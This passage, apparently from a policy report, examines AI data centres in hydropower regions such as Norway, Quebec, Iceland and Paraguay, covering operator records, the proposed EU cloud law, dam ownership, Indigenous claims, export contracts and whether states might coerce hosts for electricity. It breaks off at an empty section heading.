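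These records contain little about AI. Neither CMS nor Sands mentions any duty to report the number of chips, the amount of computing used for training, the purpose of a model or the results of safety tests. At the hypothetical site, the authorities could learn from them the French developer's name and the site's electrical capacity, but not whether the developer was training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions.

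An operator's records may also name only its direct customers. Nscale's records for Narvik would list Microsoft, but they might not list OpenAI, which said it would get computing power there through Microsoft. An investigator would then have to ask Microsoft, whose records may be in the United States.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a more demanding rule that would require American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would learn from operators how the machines were used, whereas Norway's regulation mainly identifies the people and companies responsible for them. Norway could ask for similar reports, but an operator that only provides a hall and cooling may not know how the machines are used.

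### The European Commission's cloud proposal

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a law to increase the EU's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. The proposal says that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. It warns that foreign laws could give access to European data and that foreign decisions could interrupt a service. It adds that cloud companies' "sovereign" versions of their services remove neither risk.

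The proposal would sort cloud services into four assurance levels. Providers could assess themselves for the first but would need an independent audit for the others. At level 3, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an EU owner would have to control the provider, unless the Commission had approved its home country. Level 4 would remove that exception and also require the provider to have effective control over all its software. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that the CLOUD Act in practice prevents an American company from qualifying for level 3 on its own.

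Public bodies would have to assess their risks and buy services at the right level. If an assessment required a change of provider, they would normally have up to 12 months to switch. They could make an exception if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. The Commission expects most public services not to need level 3 or 4. The rules would therefore have little effect on a private developer training a model at Narvik, although the Commission could later extend some duties to private companies in critical sectors.

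The proposal is not yet law. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November and reported that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The law would apply a year after entering into force, so public bodies probably wouldn't have to follow the new buying rules before late 2028.

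Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission has marked the proposal as relevant to the EEA, but it would bind the two countries only after a joint committee added it to the EEA agreement. They have no vote in the EU institutions that will decide the text.

The effect on Norwegian companies depends largely on how the committee adapts the ownership rules. Adding the law to the agreement would normally give them a similar status to companies from EU states. A Norwegian-owned operator such as Skygard could then sell to European public bodies at the highest levels, and a hydropower site with local owners would have an advantage over one run by Microsoft.

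Before then, Norway might count as a third country, a term the proposal doesn't define. The exception for level 3 requires a formal decision that a country's data protection is adequate, which Norway and Iceland don't have because they already apply the EU's data protection law. The drafters probably didn't intend to exclude them, but the text needs an adjustment. Canada has such a decision for commercial organisations. Its companies might qualify for level 3 if the Commission accepted Canada's other laws, and the Ontario order against OVHcloud would be an obvious point to examine.

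Although the proposal is intended to strengthen European sovereignty, it could also reduce Norway's control over where companies build, including its freedom to refuse a site. It calls for EU states to designate zones where data centres get faster permits, and aims that by 2030 operators will get all their permits within 18 months. Norway is meanwhile considering a licensing system to slow and direct the industry. The two could coexist if Norway chose the zones carefully.

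Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the proposed act would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. The narrow use of the upper levels supports this argument. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* objects instead that tests of ownership and control are blunt tools in an industry with suppliers all over the world.

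### Local ownership, contracts and encryption

Norway could encourage local companies to run the data centres, or customers could try to protect themselves. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which an American authority wants something from the Narvik site.

| Remedy | A demand for stored files | An order to stop serving the customer | A refusal of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Norwegian operator with no American business | Much harder to enforce | Harder to enforce | No protection |
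| A contract that obliges an American operator to fight orders | Delay, and sometimes a successful challenge | Delay, and sometimes a successful challenge | No protection |
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | The authority gets unreadable files | No protection | No protection |

Local ownership removes the parent company that an American court could order to act, but this protection can be temporary. The Israeli property company Azrieli bought the Norwegian data centre operator Green Mountain in 2021, and the servers stayed where they were. Local ownership also offers less protection if the Norwegian operator rents the whole site to Microsoft, because Microsoft would then control the customers' data. A Norwegian company also depends on American chips as much as an American one does, and a locally owned company in a country like Brazil may have more trouble getting them than an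 American company would.

Contracts can require an operator to tell the customer about a demand, challenge it in court and keep enough trained staff in Norway to run the site on their own. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a contract can't override a law, and a court may forbid the operator from warning its customer. In June 2025 the French Senate asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without French approval, and the executive said under oath that no such guarantee was possible.

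Encryption is the strongest protection for files in storage, if only the customer holds the keys. It works less well during training, because the chips need to process readable data. Some newer chips keep data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, so the operator can't read it while the chip is working. The customer then has to trust the chip's design and the maker's proof that the protection is switched on, and for most frontier compute the maker is Nvidia, another American company.

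Encryption also does not stop the operator from switching the machines off, and it prevents the host government, as well as foreign ones, from reading the data. Norwegian authorities who wanted to know what the French developer was training would find the same unreadable files as an American prosecutor.

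## Who owns the water and who else has claims on the power

Hydropower regions control their dams more firmly than they control the chips that use the power. Public bodies own most of the dams in Norway, Quebec and Iceland, which keeps most of the profit in public hands and makes the plants hard for foreign companies to buy. But central governments, neighbouring provinces, Indigenous peoples and foreign customers also have claims on the rivers and electricity. Some of these claims run past 2050 and will outlast several generations of chips.

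### How Norway kept its waterfalls public

In the early twentieth century foreign companies bought many Norwegian waterfalls, because private landowners owned the rivers and few Norwegians could afford to build power stations. In 1906 Parliament made foreign investors and all limited companies apply for a concession. Three years later it added the right of reversion, under which the state took over the waterfall, dam and power station without payment when a private concession ended. Under a law of 1917, according to the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2007), a private concession could last up to 60 years, while publicly owned companies received theirs without a time limit.

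Reversion resembles an obsolescing bargain that the host announces in advance. Investors knew from the start when they would lose the plant, so they could decide whether 60 years of profit justified building it. Data-centre operators in Norway face no such date because their grid connections don't expire.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority checks that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow the rules of Europe's single market. In case E-2/06 it argued that Norway's time limits on concessions discriminated against foreign investors, who could not get the unlimited concessions available to Norwegian public companies. Norway replied that the EEA agreement leaves each country free to choose its own system of property ownership, and Iceland intervened on its side. The court ruled against Norway on 26 June 2007.

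In closing the case, the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2010) explained that the court had accepted public ownership of hydropower as a legitimate aim, provided the law pursued it consistently, which Norway's law did not. Private companies could still get concessions and buy more than a third of a public concession holder, and public bodies could sell plants that had reverted to the state back to private owners. The state could also agree to an early reversion and let the old owner carry on. In all ten early reversions recorded in the judgment, the previous owner leased or bought back the rights.

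Norway complied by making its public ownership rules stricter. Under a decree of August 2007 and a law of 2008, only public bodies, or companies in which they hold at least two-thirds of the shares and votes, can get a new concession for a large waterfall. Private owners may keep their plants until their concessions end, or sell them to a public buyer. A 2009 law lets owners lease out a power station for at most 15 years.

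An AI developer therefore can't buy a large Norwegian hydropower plant. It could lease one, or take a minority stake, as the aluminium company Norsk Hydro has done. Some of Norsk Hydro's plants were due to revert to the state at the end of 2022, so it merged them into a company in which the publicly owned Lyse holds about three-quarters of the shares. Most developers would find a power purchase agreement simpler.

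### Nationalisation in Quebec and Iceland's state producer

Quebec bought out its private power companies in two stages. In 1944 the province took over Montreal's electricity monopoly and created Hydro-Québec. The Liberals then won the 1962 election with the slogan *maîtres chez nous*, "masters in our own house", and the next year Hydro-Québec bought 11 more companies for about C$600 million. Although the aim was economic independence, it borrowed US$300 million of this from American investors. René Lévesque, the minister who led the campaign, later founded the Parti Québécois. This history helps explain why Quebecers may see cheap power for foreign data centres as a question of nationhood as well as price.

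Iceland's state and the city of Reykjavík founded Landsvirkjun in 1965 to build the Búrfell dam, which supplied a foreign-owned smelter. The publicly owned company therefore depended on one foreign customer from the start. The state has owned all of it since 2007. Private investors can still own power companies, as they do at HS Orka. Since 2008, however, public bodies have generally not been allowed to sell large water rights to private companies and can only lease them for limited periods.

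Owning a dam gives the public its profits and some say over who buys its power. Landsvirkjun used that say when it turned cryptocurrency miners away. But ownership doesn't let a government read a customer's data or decide which model the customer's chips train. Even if Norway nationalised all its dams, its government would learn nothing more about the computers at Narvik, where Nscale buys the power for its first phase from Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall.

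Public owners also disagree with one another. More than 40 per cent of Norway's hydropower capacity belonged to municipalities and counties when the EFTA Court heard the case. These owners earn more when data centres push up the price of power, but their residents and local factories pay more. Municipalities without a power company face the higher bills and receive none of the extra income.

### Ottawa's powers and Quebec independence

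Quebec's authority over its generating stations comes from section 92A of Canada's constitution. Ottawa controls power lines that cross provincial or national borders, and a federal regulator issues permits for exporting electricity. Ottawa also reviews foreign investments and regulates telecommunications. It could therefore block a foreign takeover of a Quebec data-centre company on security grounds, but it couldn't make Hydro-Québec connect a data centre to the grid.

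Parliament could in theory take control of a power station by declaring it to be for "the general advantage of Canada". It hasn't made such a declaration for decades, and using one against Quebec would provoke a constitutional crisis. Ottawa has more practical influence through its money. In August 2026 it backed new power projects in Labrador with C$10 billion in financing (Khan, 2026, *Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador, Quebec sign 'historic' $70B clean energy deal*). However, Hydro-Québec's *Power generation in Labrador* (2026) stresses that its C$6.5 billion in federal financing comes "without governance rights".

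The Parti Québécois won 59 seats on 5 October 2026, five short of a majority, according to Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in* (2026). The party had promised a referendum on independence during its first term, but Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* (2026) reports that St-Pierre Plamondon is not treating it as an immediate priority. He would need votes from another party to pass a referendum law.

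Independence would change less about the dams than about the rules around them, because the province already owns Hydro-Québec.

| Asset or arrangement | What would probably stay the same | What would be open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dams in Quebec | Hydro-Québec's ownership | Treaties with Indigenous peoples to which Ottawa is also a party |
| Contracts with New York and New England | Prices, quantities and delivery points | Export permits, trade terms and tariffs |
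| Churchill Falls, in Labrador | The power contract and Hydro-Québec's 34.2 per cent stake | The plant would be in a foreign country, whose government could regulate the exports |
| Advanced American chips | Chips already installed | Access to new ones without a licence, which Quebec now has as part of Canada |
| Personal data from the European Union | Data already stored | The EU's approval of Canadian data protection, which wouldn't automatically cover a new state |

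The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1998 that Quebec has no right to secede unilaterally, but that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The talks would have to cover minority and Indigenous rights. This could matter greatly for the dams, because the La Grande complex, which accounts for nearly half of Hydro-Québec's capacity, stands on land that the Cree have long used and claimed. In a separate Cree referendum in 1995, about 96 per cent of voters chose to stay in Canada with their territory.

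### Indigenous consent and payment

Quebec started building the La Grande complex in the early 1970s without asking the Cree or Inuit. In 1973 a judge ordered the work to stop, but an appeal court suspended the order within a week. The Cree and Inuit then negotiated while construction continued. In the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of 1975, they gave up their claims to most of the land in return for C$225 million, ownership of some areas, hunting rights and a role in reviewing future projects.

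The Cree got much better terms for the next large project. In 2002 they agreed to let Hydro-Québec divert the Rupert River, and Quebec promised about C$70 million a year for most of the following 50 years. By then the Cree had shown that they could stop a dam. After they campaigned in the United States against the planned Great Whale complex, New York cancelled a large purchase contract in 1992, and Quebec shelved the project two years later. The foreign customer gave the Cree leverage they had lacked in court. A data centre operator that has publicly promised to use clean power might be open to similar pressure.

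In Labrador, the Churchill Falls project flooded Innu hunting grounds and graves in the 1970s without consultation or compensation. In 2011 Newfoundland and Labrador agreed to pay the Innu Nation, which represents the Labrador Innu, C$2 million a year until 2041. In 2025 Hydro-Québec reached a settlement with the Innu Nation worth C$87 million over 16 years.

The same river may now get another large dam, at Gull Island. Khan lists the Innu Nation among the parties to the federal announcement of August 2026, and the provincial government said it had begun talks about making the Innu "full partners". But *Churchill River energy agreement with Quebec not open for renegotiation, says N.L* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in late October Grand Chief Jodie Ashini complained that the Innu had no part in the energy negotiations. Both accounts may be true, since the federal announcement is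 separate from the contract between the two power companies.

Canadian law requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples whose rights a project may affect and, where the harm is serious, to accommodate them. It doesn't generally give them a veto, though building on land where a court has recognised their title requires consent or a strong justification. The power companies' agreement includes a non-binding commitment to "consulting Indigenous communities" but doesn't mention consent.

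Norway's best-known recent Sámi case concerns wind power, which northern data centres would need if they used up the hydropower surplus. In October 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licences for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula, part-owned by Statkraft, were invalid because the turbines violated reindeer herders' right to practise their culture. The turbines were already running and were not removed. Settlements in 2023 and 2024 gave each of the two herding groups about 7 million kroner a year for 25 years, and the state promised replacement grazing land. The herders can also refuse any extension when the licences run out.

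Norwegian law required consultation at Fosen but not consent. The court still limited the harm a project may do, whatever the consultation concludes. A developer counting on new northern wind farms has to allow for the risk that a court will find the harm too great, even after the government has issued a licence. A data centre powered by an existing dam usually needs no new consent from the people who lost land to the dam.

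### The Churchill Falls contract

Under the 1969 contract, which expires on 31 August 2041, Hydro-Québec pays 0.2 Canadian cents per kWh for most of the output of Churchill Falls. Smellie (2026) reports that Newfoundland and Labrador tried several times to overturn the contract in court and failed. A new provincial government ordered a review of the 2024 memorandum meant to replace the contract. The review found against the memorandum, which expired in April 2026.

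Hydro-Québec's *Definitive Cooperation and Implementation Agreement* (2026), signed on 17 August with the province's power company, NL Hydro, sets out new terms:

- New contracts for Churchill Falls would run from the start of 2027 to the end of 2077.
- The partners would upgrade the existing plant to about 6,700 MW and build 2,250 MW or 2,700 MW at Gull Island.
- Hydro-Québec could use up to 6,915 MW and NL Hydro up to 2,350 MW once the work is complete.
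- In dry years NL Hydro would get its share of Churchill Falls first, and Hydro-Québec would bear the shortage.

Hydro-Québec puts the price of its Labrador power at 6 cents per kWh, against a projected 17 cents for other new generation after 2035. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Newfoundland and Labrador Reaches Historic Deal with Government of Quebec* (2026) values the agreement at C$49 billion for the province in 2026 values, up from C$36 billion in 2024 values under the 2024 memorandum. At the 5.8 per cent discount rate the two companies use, C$36 billion in 2024 is equivalent to about C$40 billion in 2026, so around a third of the apparent gain comes from changing the date.

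The province also says it has secured 985 MW of transmission to other markets. Only 265 MW of this is a reservation on Quebec's lines, and NL Hydro already had it. For the other 720 MW, NL Hydro would sell its power to Hydro-Québec at the Labrador border for prices based on the American and Ontario markets. Newfoundland would earn more than it does now, but Hydro-Québec would keep the American customers.

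One clause in the agreement could affect where data centres go. With three years' notice, NL Hydro may take back power it has sold to Hydro-Québec at these export prices, or at the agreement's premium price, if it uses the power to meet demand in the province. A data centre in Labrador would presumably count. If NL Hydro took back power to supply one, Quebec would have to replace some of its cheapest future supply.

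The commercial terms are not yet binding. Newfoundland's legislature approved the agreement in September, by a thin margin according to *Newfoundland and Labrador votes in favour of Quebec energy agreement worth billions* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The companies aim to sign final contracts by 31 December, and the agreement lapses on 31 March 2027 unless they extend it. *Premier-Elect Plamondon Promises to Bring Churchill Falls Deal to National Assembly* (Fagan, 2026) reports that St-Pierre Plamondon promised to bring the deal before Quebec's legislature. Newfoundland's premier, Tony Wakeham, said in late October that the deal wasn't open for renegotiation, and had heard no sign that Quebec wanted to reopen it. The 1969 contract stays in force until the companies sign.

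### Power promised to New York and New England

Hydro-Québec has two large long-term export contracts, and both started deliveries in 2026. One supplies New York City with up to 1,250 MW and about 10.4 TWh a year for 25 years, over the Champlain Hudson Power Express line. The other supplies Massachusetts with about 9.5 TWh a year for 20 years, through a 1,200 MW line across Maine.

Together they come to roughly 20 TWh a year, more than the 11.8 TWh Hydro-Québec sold outside the province in 2025. That is enough energy to run more than 2,200 MW of data centres continuously. Quebec has promised American households and businesses over twice the capacity it expects its own data centres to use at their peak in 2035.

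Hydro-Québec's export contracts let it deliver less and pay penalties rather than empty its reservoirs. A government that kept the power at home would have to pay those penalties and might find it harder to sign the next contract. The New York contract doesn't require Hydro-Québec to guarantee capacity in winter, when Quebec needs it most. Stopping exports would therefore free a lot of energy for data centres but would free less capacity on the coldest mornings.

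### Norway's cables and the Itaipu treaty

Undersea cables with a combined capacity of about 5,200 MW link Norway to Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, and power flows towards whichever side has the higher price. Foreign buyers aren't entitled to a fixed quantity, but they can outbid a Norwegian data centre. The EEA agreement generally forbids Norway from blocking exports just to keep prices low at home.

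Norwegians argue about the cables more than almost any other energy question. In January 2025 the Centre Party left the government in a dispute over EU energy rules. The Labour Party then promised not to replace the two oldest cables to Denmark, which carry about 500 MW and are nearing the end of their lives. Letting a cable expire is easier under EEA law than switching it off. Losing the two cables would lower prices somewhat in southern Norway, which would help data centres there, but it would also leave less backup in a dry year.

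Paraguay has a stronger claim to its power than Norway's foreign customers have to theirs, but less freedom to sell it. Under a 1973 treaty, Paraguay and Brazil each own half of the 14,000 MW Itaipu dam, on the river between them, and each must offer its unused power to the other. Paraguay uses much less than half, so Brazil has bought the rest for decades, at a price that Paraguayans consider far too low. In 2009 Brazil agreed to triple the extra payment it makes for this power, to US$360 million a year.

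The treaty's financial terms came up for revision in 2023, by which time Brazil and Paraguay had paid off the dam's debt. In 2024 they set a tariff of US$19.28 per kilowatt a month through 2026 and agreed that Paraguay should be able to sell power on Brazil's open market. They missed deadlines for a full revision in 2024 and 2025, the second time after a dispute over Brazilian spying.

Paraguay can't sell its share of Itaipu's power to Argentina, but the treaty doesn't stop it from using that power at home and selling what it produces abroad. Cryptocurrency miners have already done this. A data centre would also give Paraguay a way around Brazil, its only foreign buyer, much as the clause on domestic demand might do for Newfoundland. Paraguay would gain much only if the data centre paid more for the power than Brazil does.

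### Exporting 1 TWh or selling it to a data centre

The table compares what Hydro-Québec would earn from 1 TWh a year of spare power if it exported the power or sold it to a data centre in Quebec. It uses the average export prices of 2024 and 2025 and the present and proposed data-centre rates. It then subtracts Hydro-Québec's two cost estimates, 6 cents per kWh for supply from Labrador and 17 cents for other new generation after 2035.

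| Buyer | Price per kWh | Revenue | Left after supply at 6 cents | Left after supply at 17 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export at the 2025 price | 14.4 cents | C$144m | C$84m | −C$26m |
| Export at the 2024 price | 10 cents | C$100m | C$40m | −C$70m |
| Data centre at the present rate | 6.82 cents | C$68m | C$8m | −C$102m |
| Data centre at the proposed rate | 13 cents | C$130m | C$70m | −C$40m |

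At the present rate, Quebec earns more from exports in either year. At the proposed rate, whether exports earn more depends on foreign prices, and the 2025 average is probably too high to rely on. If the power has to come from new plants at a cost of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, Quebec loses money on both customers and would do better not to build them.

A data centre running at 95 per cent of capacity would need about 120 MW to use 1 TWh a year. At an assumed one permanent job per MW, it would employ 120 people, while exporting the power would create almost no new jobs. Supplying the data centre at the present rate instead of exporting the power at the 2025 price would cost Quebec C$76 million a year, or more than C$600,000 per job. At the proposed rate, the cost falls to about C$117,000 per job, which wages, local taxes and construction work might justify. At the 2024 export price, the data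 centre would bring in more money than exports, as well as the jobs.

The two choices also leave Quebec dependent in different ways. It can freely stop short-term exports in a dry year, but not deliveries under a long export contract or firm supply to a data centre. The data centre may also leave when its chips wear out. Hydro-Québec could then sell the 1 TWh abroad if the lines had room. Landsvirkjun couldn't, because Iceland has no export cable. If a customer of that size left, the country's demand would fall by about a twentieth until Landsvirkjun found another.

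## Could power scarcity lead states to coerce hydropower regions?

Contracts and treaties settle most claims on a region's hydropower, but they protect a host only if stronger states respect them. If a shortage of electricity slowed AI development, a government might threaten a host that wouldn't sell it power. States have used threats and force against places with large power plants, though rarely just to get the electricity. A buyer can usually replace 1,000 MW of hydropower with other sources for less than a serious dispute would cost. Coercion would be more tempting during a long shortage of gas turbines, or in an AI race that leaders expected to end within a few years.

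### Threats and offers

Coercion means harming another government, or threatening to, until it does something it would otherwise refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966), as opposed to deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting. A useful test is whether refusing leaves the host worse off than if nobody had asked. Quebec is no worse off after turning down a company that offers twice the usual price for power, but it is if another government punishes the refusal with a new tariff on Quebec aluminium.

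Bargaining is harder to distinguish from coercion in trade talks. A state that withholds a tariff cut it never promised is bargaining, while one that threatens to cancel an existing agreement comes close to coercion. The United States could use AI chips in either way, by offering a country easier access to them in return for electricity or by threatening to stop deliveries the country already relies on.

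The United States' recent agreement with Paraguay looks like an offer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested using Paraguay's surplus power from the Itaipu dam for AI, a remark Asia Times dates to May 2025. The Brazilian Report's *Dam Yankees* quotes him telling senators that someone smart would "open up an AI facility" there. On 23 October 2026, Paraguay signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and pledged its hydropower and critical minerals, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026).

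A day earlier the American company Crusoe, which built OpenAI's site at Abilene, announced a data centre in Paraguay with the local firm Araico. It plans to have the first computing capacity running by mid-2027 (ABC Color, 2026, *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos*). The public utility, ANDE, will supply Itaipu power at a special price, and its workers complained that neither the terms nor the benefit to the country was clear (Ríos, 2026, *Acuerdo entre empresa estadounidense y la Itaipú*). ANDE's president did not answer questions about the contract (Bogarín, 2026, *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA*). Even if Paraguay made a poor deal, that wouldn't mean it was coerced, but the secrecy makes it harder to know what American officials offered or hinted at.

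Brazil had a motive to pressure Paraguay over its deal with the US on Itaipu's energy, because Brazil buys the part of Paraguay's share that Paraguay doesn't use. Specialists expect Paraguay to need its whole share by 2030 (Fantin, *Como o acordo EUA-Paraguai em Itaipu afeta a energia no Brasil*, 2026). Brazil's government said little at first while its embassy studied the agreements (webindia123, *Brazil reviews US-Paraguay deal on Itaipu energy for AI projects*, 2026). By December, a senior source in President Lula's foreign-policy team was promising that Brazil would not take a "sub-imperialist" stance (webindia123, *Brazil rules out pressuring Paraguay over US data centre deal*, 2026).

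Brazil has little need to coerce Paraguay. According to Fantin, the data centre doesn't breach the Itaipu treaty. Brazil could also replace the power with wind, solar and other plants, and might pay less for it. Negotiators from the two countries are due to meet on 16 December to discuss Itaipu's tariff, according to *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan retomar este mes las negociaciones sobre Itaipú* (Ríos and Garay Caballero, 2026).

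### The argument for expecting coercion

The case for expecting coercion rests on four premises, and all of them have to hold at once:

1. A shortage of electricity limits how fast a state's AI can advance.
2. A lead in AI brings a strategic advantage over other states.
3. Hydropower is hard to replace in time.
4. Threats or force can secure it at an acceptable cost.

Long waits for grid connections are good evidence that electricity limits AI. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists energy beside minerals, chips and computing as part of AI's "physical backbone". But more power helps only if a developer can also get the chips and buildings to use it.

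The amounts of power involved are also small. A 1,000 MW site running all year would use less than 2 per cent of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. Norway's entire electricity surplus in a normal year would supply about 1,700 MW.

People disagree about how much of an advantage AI brings. A state with better models might find flaws in a rival's computer systems or design weapons faster. It might also speed up its AI research, which could make a small lead grow. But rivals copy methods and sometimes steal them, so a lead may last only months. Even if AI proves decisive, the extra 1,000 MW gained by coercing a hydropower region seems unlikely to decide the outcome, because single American sites already have about that much. Leaders can still act on the mistaken belief that it would.

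### What it costs to replace 1,000 MW

A buyer replacing 1,000 MW of steady hydropower needs 8.76 TWh a year from another source. The table uses round assumptions for plants ordered in 2026 and charges a tenth of each plant's construction cost every year. Chips, buildings and other non-electricity items would cost US$6.9 billion a year, scaled up from the earlier 100 MW example. The fourth column adds each power bill to that amount and compares the total with that of a site paying Quebec's present rate.

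| Source of power | Cost to build | Yearly cost of power | Increase in the site's total cost | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec hydropower, present rate | – | US$430m | – | Depends on the minister and the grid |
| Quebec hydropower, proposed rate | – | US$820m | 5% | Depends on the minister and the grid |
| Gas | US$3.1bn | US$590m | 2% | 1–2 years with small turbines, about 5 with large ones |
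| Solar with batteries | US$10bn | US$1.1bn | 9% | 2–4 years |
| Nuclear | US$12bn | US$1.5bn | 14% | About 10 years |

The gas estimate uses the earlier plant and fuel prices and adds a quarter more turbines to cover breakdowns. If the price of gas doubled, the yearly cost would rise to about US$840 million, close to the cost of power at Quebec's proposed rate. A country that imported gas at three times the American price would pay about as much as it would for solar with batteries. The plant would also emit roughly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

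Solar power needs far more equipment, because the panels must also charge batteries for use at night. The table assumes 6,000 MW of panels at US$1,100 per kW and 17,000 MWh of batteries at US$200 per kWh. In a very sunny desert, these could supply about 97 per cent of the site's electricity, and another source would have to supply the rest. The panels would cover around 150 square kilometres.

The nuclear row assumes US$11,000 per kW, which may be too low. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly US$35 billion for about 2,200 MW, or US$16,000 per kW. At that price, nuclear power would raise the site's total cost by more than a fifth.

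All these increases are small compared with the roughly US$30 billion that the chips and buildings would cost up front, so any state that could afford to fill a 1,000 MW site with chips could also afford to replace hydropower. The wait for replacement power could be a bigger problem than the price, especially for a state with neither gas nor much sun.

The table leaves out another drawback of coerced hydropower. Unless power lines ran to the coercing state, that state would have to put its data centre in the host jurisdiction, leaving US$30 billion of equipment within reach of the government it had threatened.

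### How often pressure works

Governments often fail to get their way through threats. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 episodes of economic sanctions and judged about a third at least partly successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only 5 of the 40 successes that an earlier edition of their book had found among 115 cases. He excluded many of the others because military force better explained the result.

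Military threats did somewhat better. Of the 210 demands backed by threats of force in Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), about 41 per cent succeeded. But states choose when to make threats, and many of these demands were limited. A demand for a large share of a country's electricity would probably meet more resistance.

Research on water gives little reason to expect wars over rivers. In *Conflict and Cooperation Along International Waterways* (1998), Aaron Wolf found that water was even a partial cause of only seven of 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994. The only true war over water he identified was fought about 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities. In *International Waters* (2003), Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano counted 37 violent disputes over water between 1948 and 1999, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. Governments cooperated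 over shared rivers more than twice as often as they quarrelled.

Oil is a closer comparison, because states need it for their economies and armed forces. Emily Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), found no case in which a country started a major war simply to take another's oil. The nearest examples came during wider wars, such as Japan's conquest of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, in 1941–42. Jeff Colgan, however, linked a quarter to a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil in *Fueling the Fire* (2013). That figure covers many kinds of link besides fights to own oil, such as oil income that lets an aggressive leader take more risks.

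An occupier would generally find hydropower harder to use than oil. It can store oil and ship it by tanker, but a captured dam is useful only while the turbines and power lines work and customers keep using the electricity. The studies are seriously limited as a guide to AI, because they cover few cases where leaders thought a resource would soon decide a contest between great powers. One such case is Japan, which chose war in 1941 after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil and left it with stocks that would last perhaps two years.

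### The record in five cases

The cases below all involve a stronger state and a place with large power plants or shared rivers. They differ in whether the stronger state wanted the electricity and whether it used coercion.

| Case | Threats or force? | Was electricity a documented aim? | Result for the stronger state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany in Norway, 1940–45 | Force | Yes, to make aluminium, but other aims came first | Much less aluminium than planned |
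| Brazil and Paraguay, 2022–23 | No, spying | Yes, the price of Itaipu power | Paraguay suspended the talks |
| United States and Canada since 2025 | Threats and tariffs | Only in the Columbia River talks | Canada dropped a tax on technology companies |
| United States and Greenland since 2025 | Threats | Not among the main stated reasons | Further negotiations |
| Russia at Zaporizhzhia since 2022 | Force | Yes, at least after the seizure | No electricity by November 2026 |

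### German aircraft and Norwegian dams

Germany's occupation of Norway comes closest to the feared case of a state taking a hydropower region to supply a strategic industry. Hitler mainly wanted Norwegian ports and access to Swedish iron ore, but Hermann Göring was also interested in Norwegian energy for making aluminium for aircraft, as the historian Hans Otto Frøland describes in Norwegian SciTech News' *Hermann Göring’s Luftwaffe and the $6 billion deal*.

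Göring's Luftwaffe, the German air force, used large amounts of aluminium and magnesium, and German planners had prepared before the war to exploit industry in countries they meant to occupy, as Hydro's *1943 first taste of cold metal* recounts. The light-metal programme became the largest economic project in occupied Norway, according to Storeide's *Angst, Anpassung oder Anregung* (2017).

Vestfoldmuseene's *Resistance and cooperation* gives Norway's starting output as 37,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, and Science Norway describes a plan to increase production sevenfold, which implies about 260,000 tonnes a year. Smelters of the period needed roughly 20 MWh per tonne, so the plan would have required about 5 TWh a year. That is about 600 MW of constant power, or about as much as a fairly large AI site would use today.

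The Germans never came close to that output. Norway had electricity but no bauxite, or aluminium ore, so the smelters depended on imports. In the summer of 1943 Allied bombers badly damaged the new plants at Herøya and killed many people. A state that seized dams to power AI would also depend on imports, in its case of chips, and its data centres would be equally obvious targets.

Sogner shows in *A Disrupting Strategic Metal* that Scandinavian businessmen supported the building of new aluminium plants under German control. Local companies may see an opportunity in an occupier's plans, so a state coercing a hydropower region would not always face united opposition there.

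### Spying over the price of Itaipu's power

Brazil's intelligence agency spied on Paraguay between June 2022 and March 2023, and in this case the motive was clearly electricity. The operation reportedly aimed to get confidential information from the Paraguayan officials negotiating over Itaipu. Brazil's government acknowledged the operation in 2025, saying that it had begun under the previous president, Jair Bolsonaro, and that Lula's government had stopped it when it found out (Vilela (2025), in *Brazil engages in talks with Paraguay to defuse crisis over espionage*).

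The details remain uncertain. The Independent repeats a report by the Brazilian news site UOL that agents entered Paraguayan computer systems to learn about the tariff talks. Paraguay's foreign minister said at the time that there was no evidence of an attack on the country's systems.

Brazil's spying wasn't coercion, because Brazil threatened nobody. But spying can help a state bargain harder by revealing the lowest price the other side will accept. Here it backfired, because Paraguay suspended the negotiations. They remained suspended until November 2025, when Brazil handed over a confidential report and Paraguay declared the matter closed, according to Laboissière (2025), in *Brazil and Paraguay to resume talks on Itaipu dam in December*.

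### American pressure on Canada and Greenland

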